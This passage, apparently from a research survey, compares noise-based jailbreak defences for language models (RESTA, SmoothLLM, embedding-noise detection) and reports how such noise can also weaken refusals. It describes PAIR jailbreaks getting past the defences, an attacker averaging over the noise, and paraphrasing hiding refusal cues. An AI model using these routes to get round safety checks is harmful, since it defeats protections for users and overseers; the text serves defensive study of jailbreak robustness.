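| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | not listed | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA is clearly the better compromise, especially at σ = 0.4, where the answers are almost as useful as before. But half of the PAIR attacks still work at that setting, and stronger noise makes the model much worse at following instructions. Hase and colleagues report different kinds of noise for different attacks, but an operator has to choose one before knowing which attack will come. The attack prompts were all ready-made, so none were adapted to get past the noise. An attacker who has the weights could average over the noise, as with images.

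Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, detect attacks by searching for embedding noise that makes the model refuse a prompt, and block the prompt if they find any. In their trials, they found such noise for every jailbreak prompt and for none of the harmless ones. Noise strengths that caused a refusal alternated with strengths that had no effect, and very strong noise produced gibberish, so random noise of one fixed strength could easily miss an attack. Lin and colleagues measure false alarms on ordinary instructions, but harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder and better test, because the model is already close to refusing them.

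### When noise weakens safety training

Noise can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%.

SmoothLLM seems to have a similar side effect. When Mia and colleagues sent 200 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak at all, the defence made the models answer more of them:

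| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B answers | Llama 3.1 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67% | 2.51% |
| SmoothLLM | 11.46% | 8.00% |
| Paraphrasing | 10.44% | 6.50% |

The increases for SmoothLLM are about 15 and 11 extra answers, or two and a half to three times the sampling error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Mia and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Since paraphrasing has the same effect, the altered wording may hide the cues that normally trigger a refusal. If so, a defence can block disguised requests while letting more undisguised ones through, and a test that uses only jailbreaks won't detect this.

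Noise doesn't always push a model towards harmful answers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times before producing each token. Moderate noise made the reasoning versions of one such model, Ouro, refuse more often, because they skipped their reasoning and gave a one-line refusal. Noise four times as strong stopped some of the models from refusing, but they produced broken or off-topic text instead of harmful answers. Testers therefore need to read the outputs, because counting refusals alone would make this look like a loss of safety.

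These models had presumably not learned to work with the noise. Image networks tolerate noise much better after training on it, and some evidence suggests the same is true of text. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how the training text was split into tokens, so that the same word could appear as different sequences of pieces. A Llama model with about a billion parameters, trained in the usual way, lost 29.8% of its accuracy when they split the test text at random. Training on random splits made models more robust to both random and adversarial changes, without lowering accuracy or slowing their answers. The experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show whether such training also makes refusals more stable.
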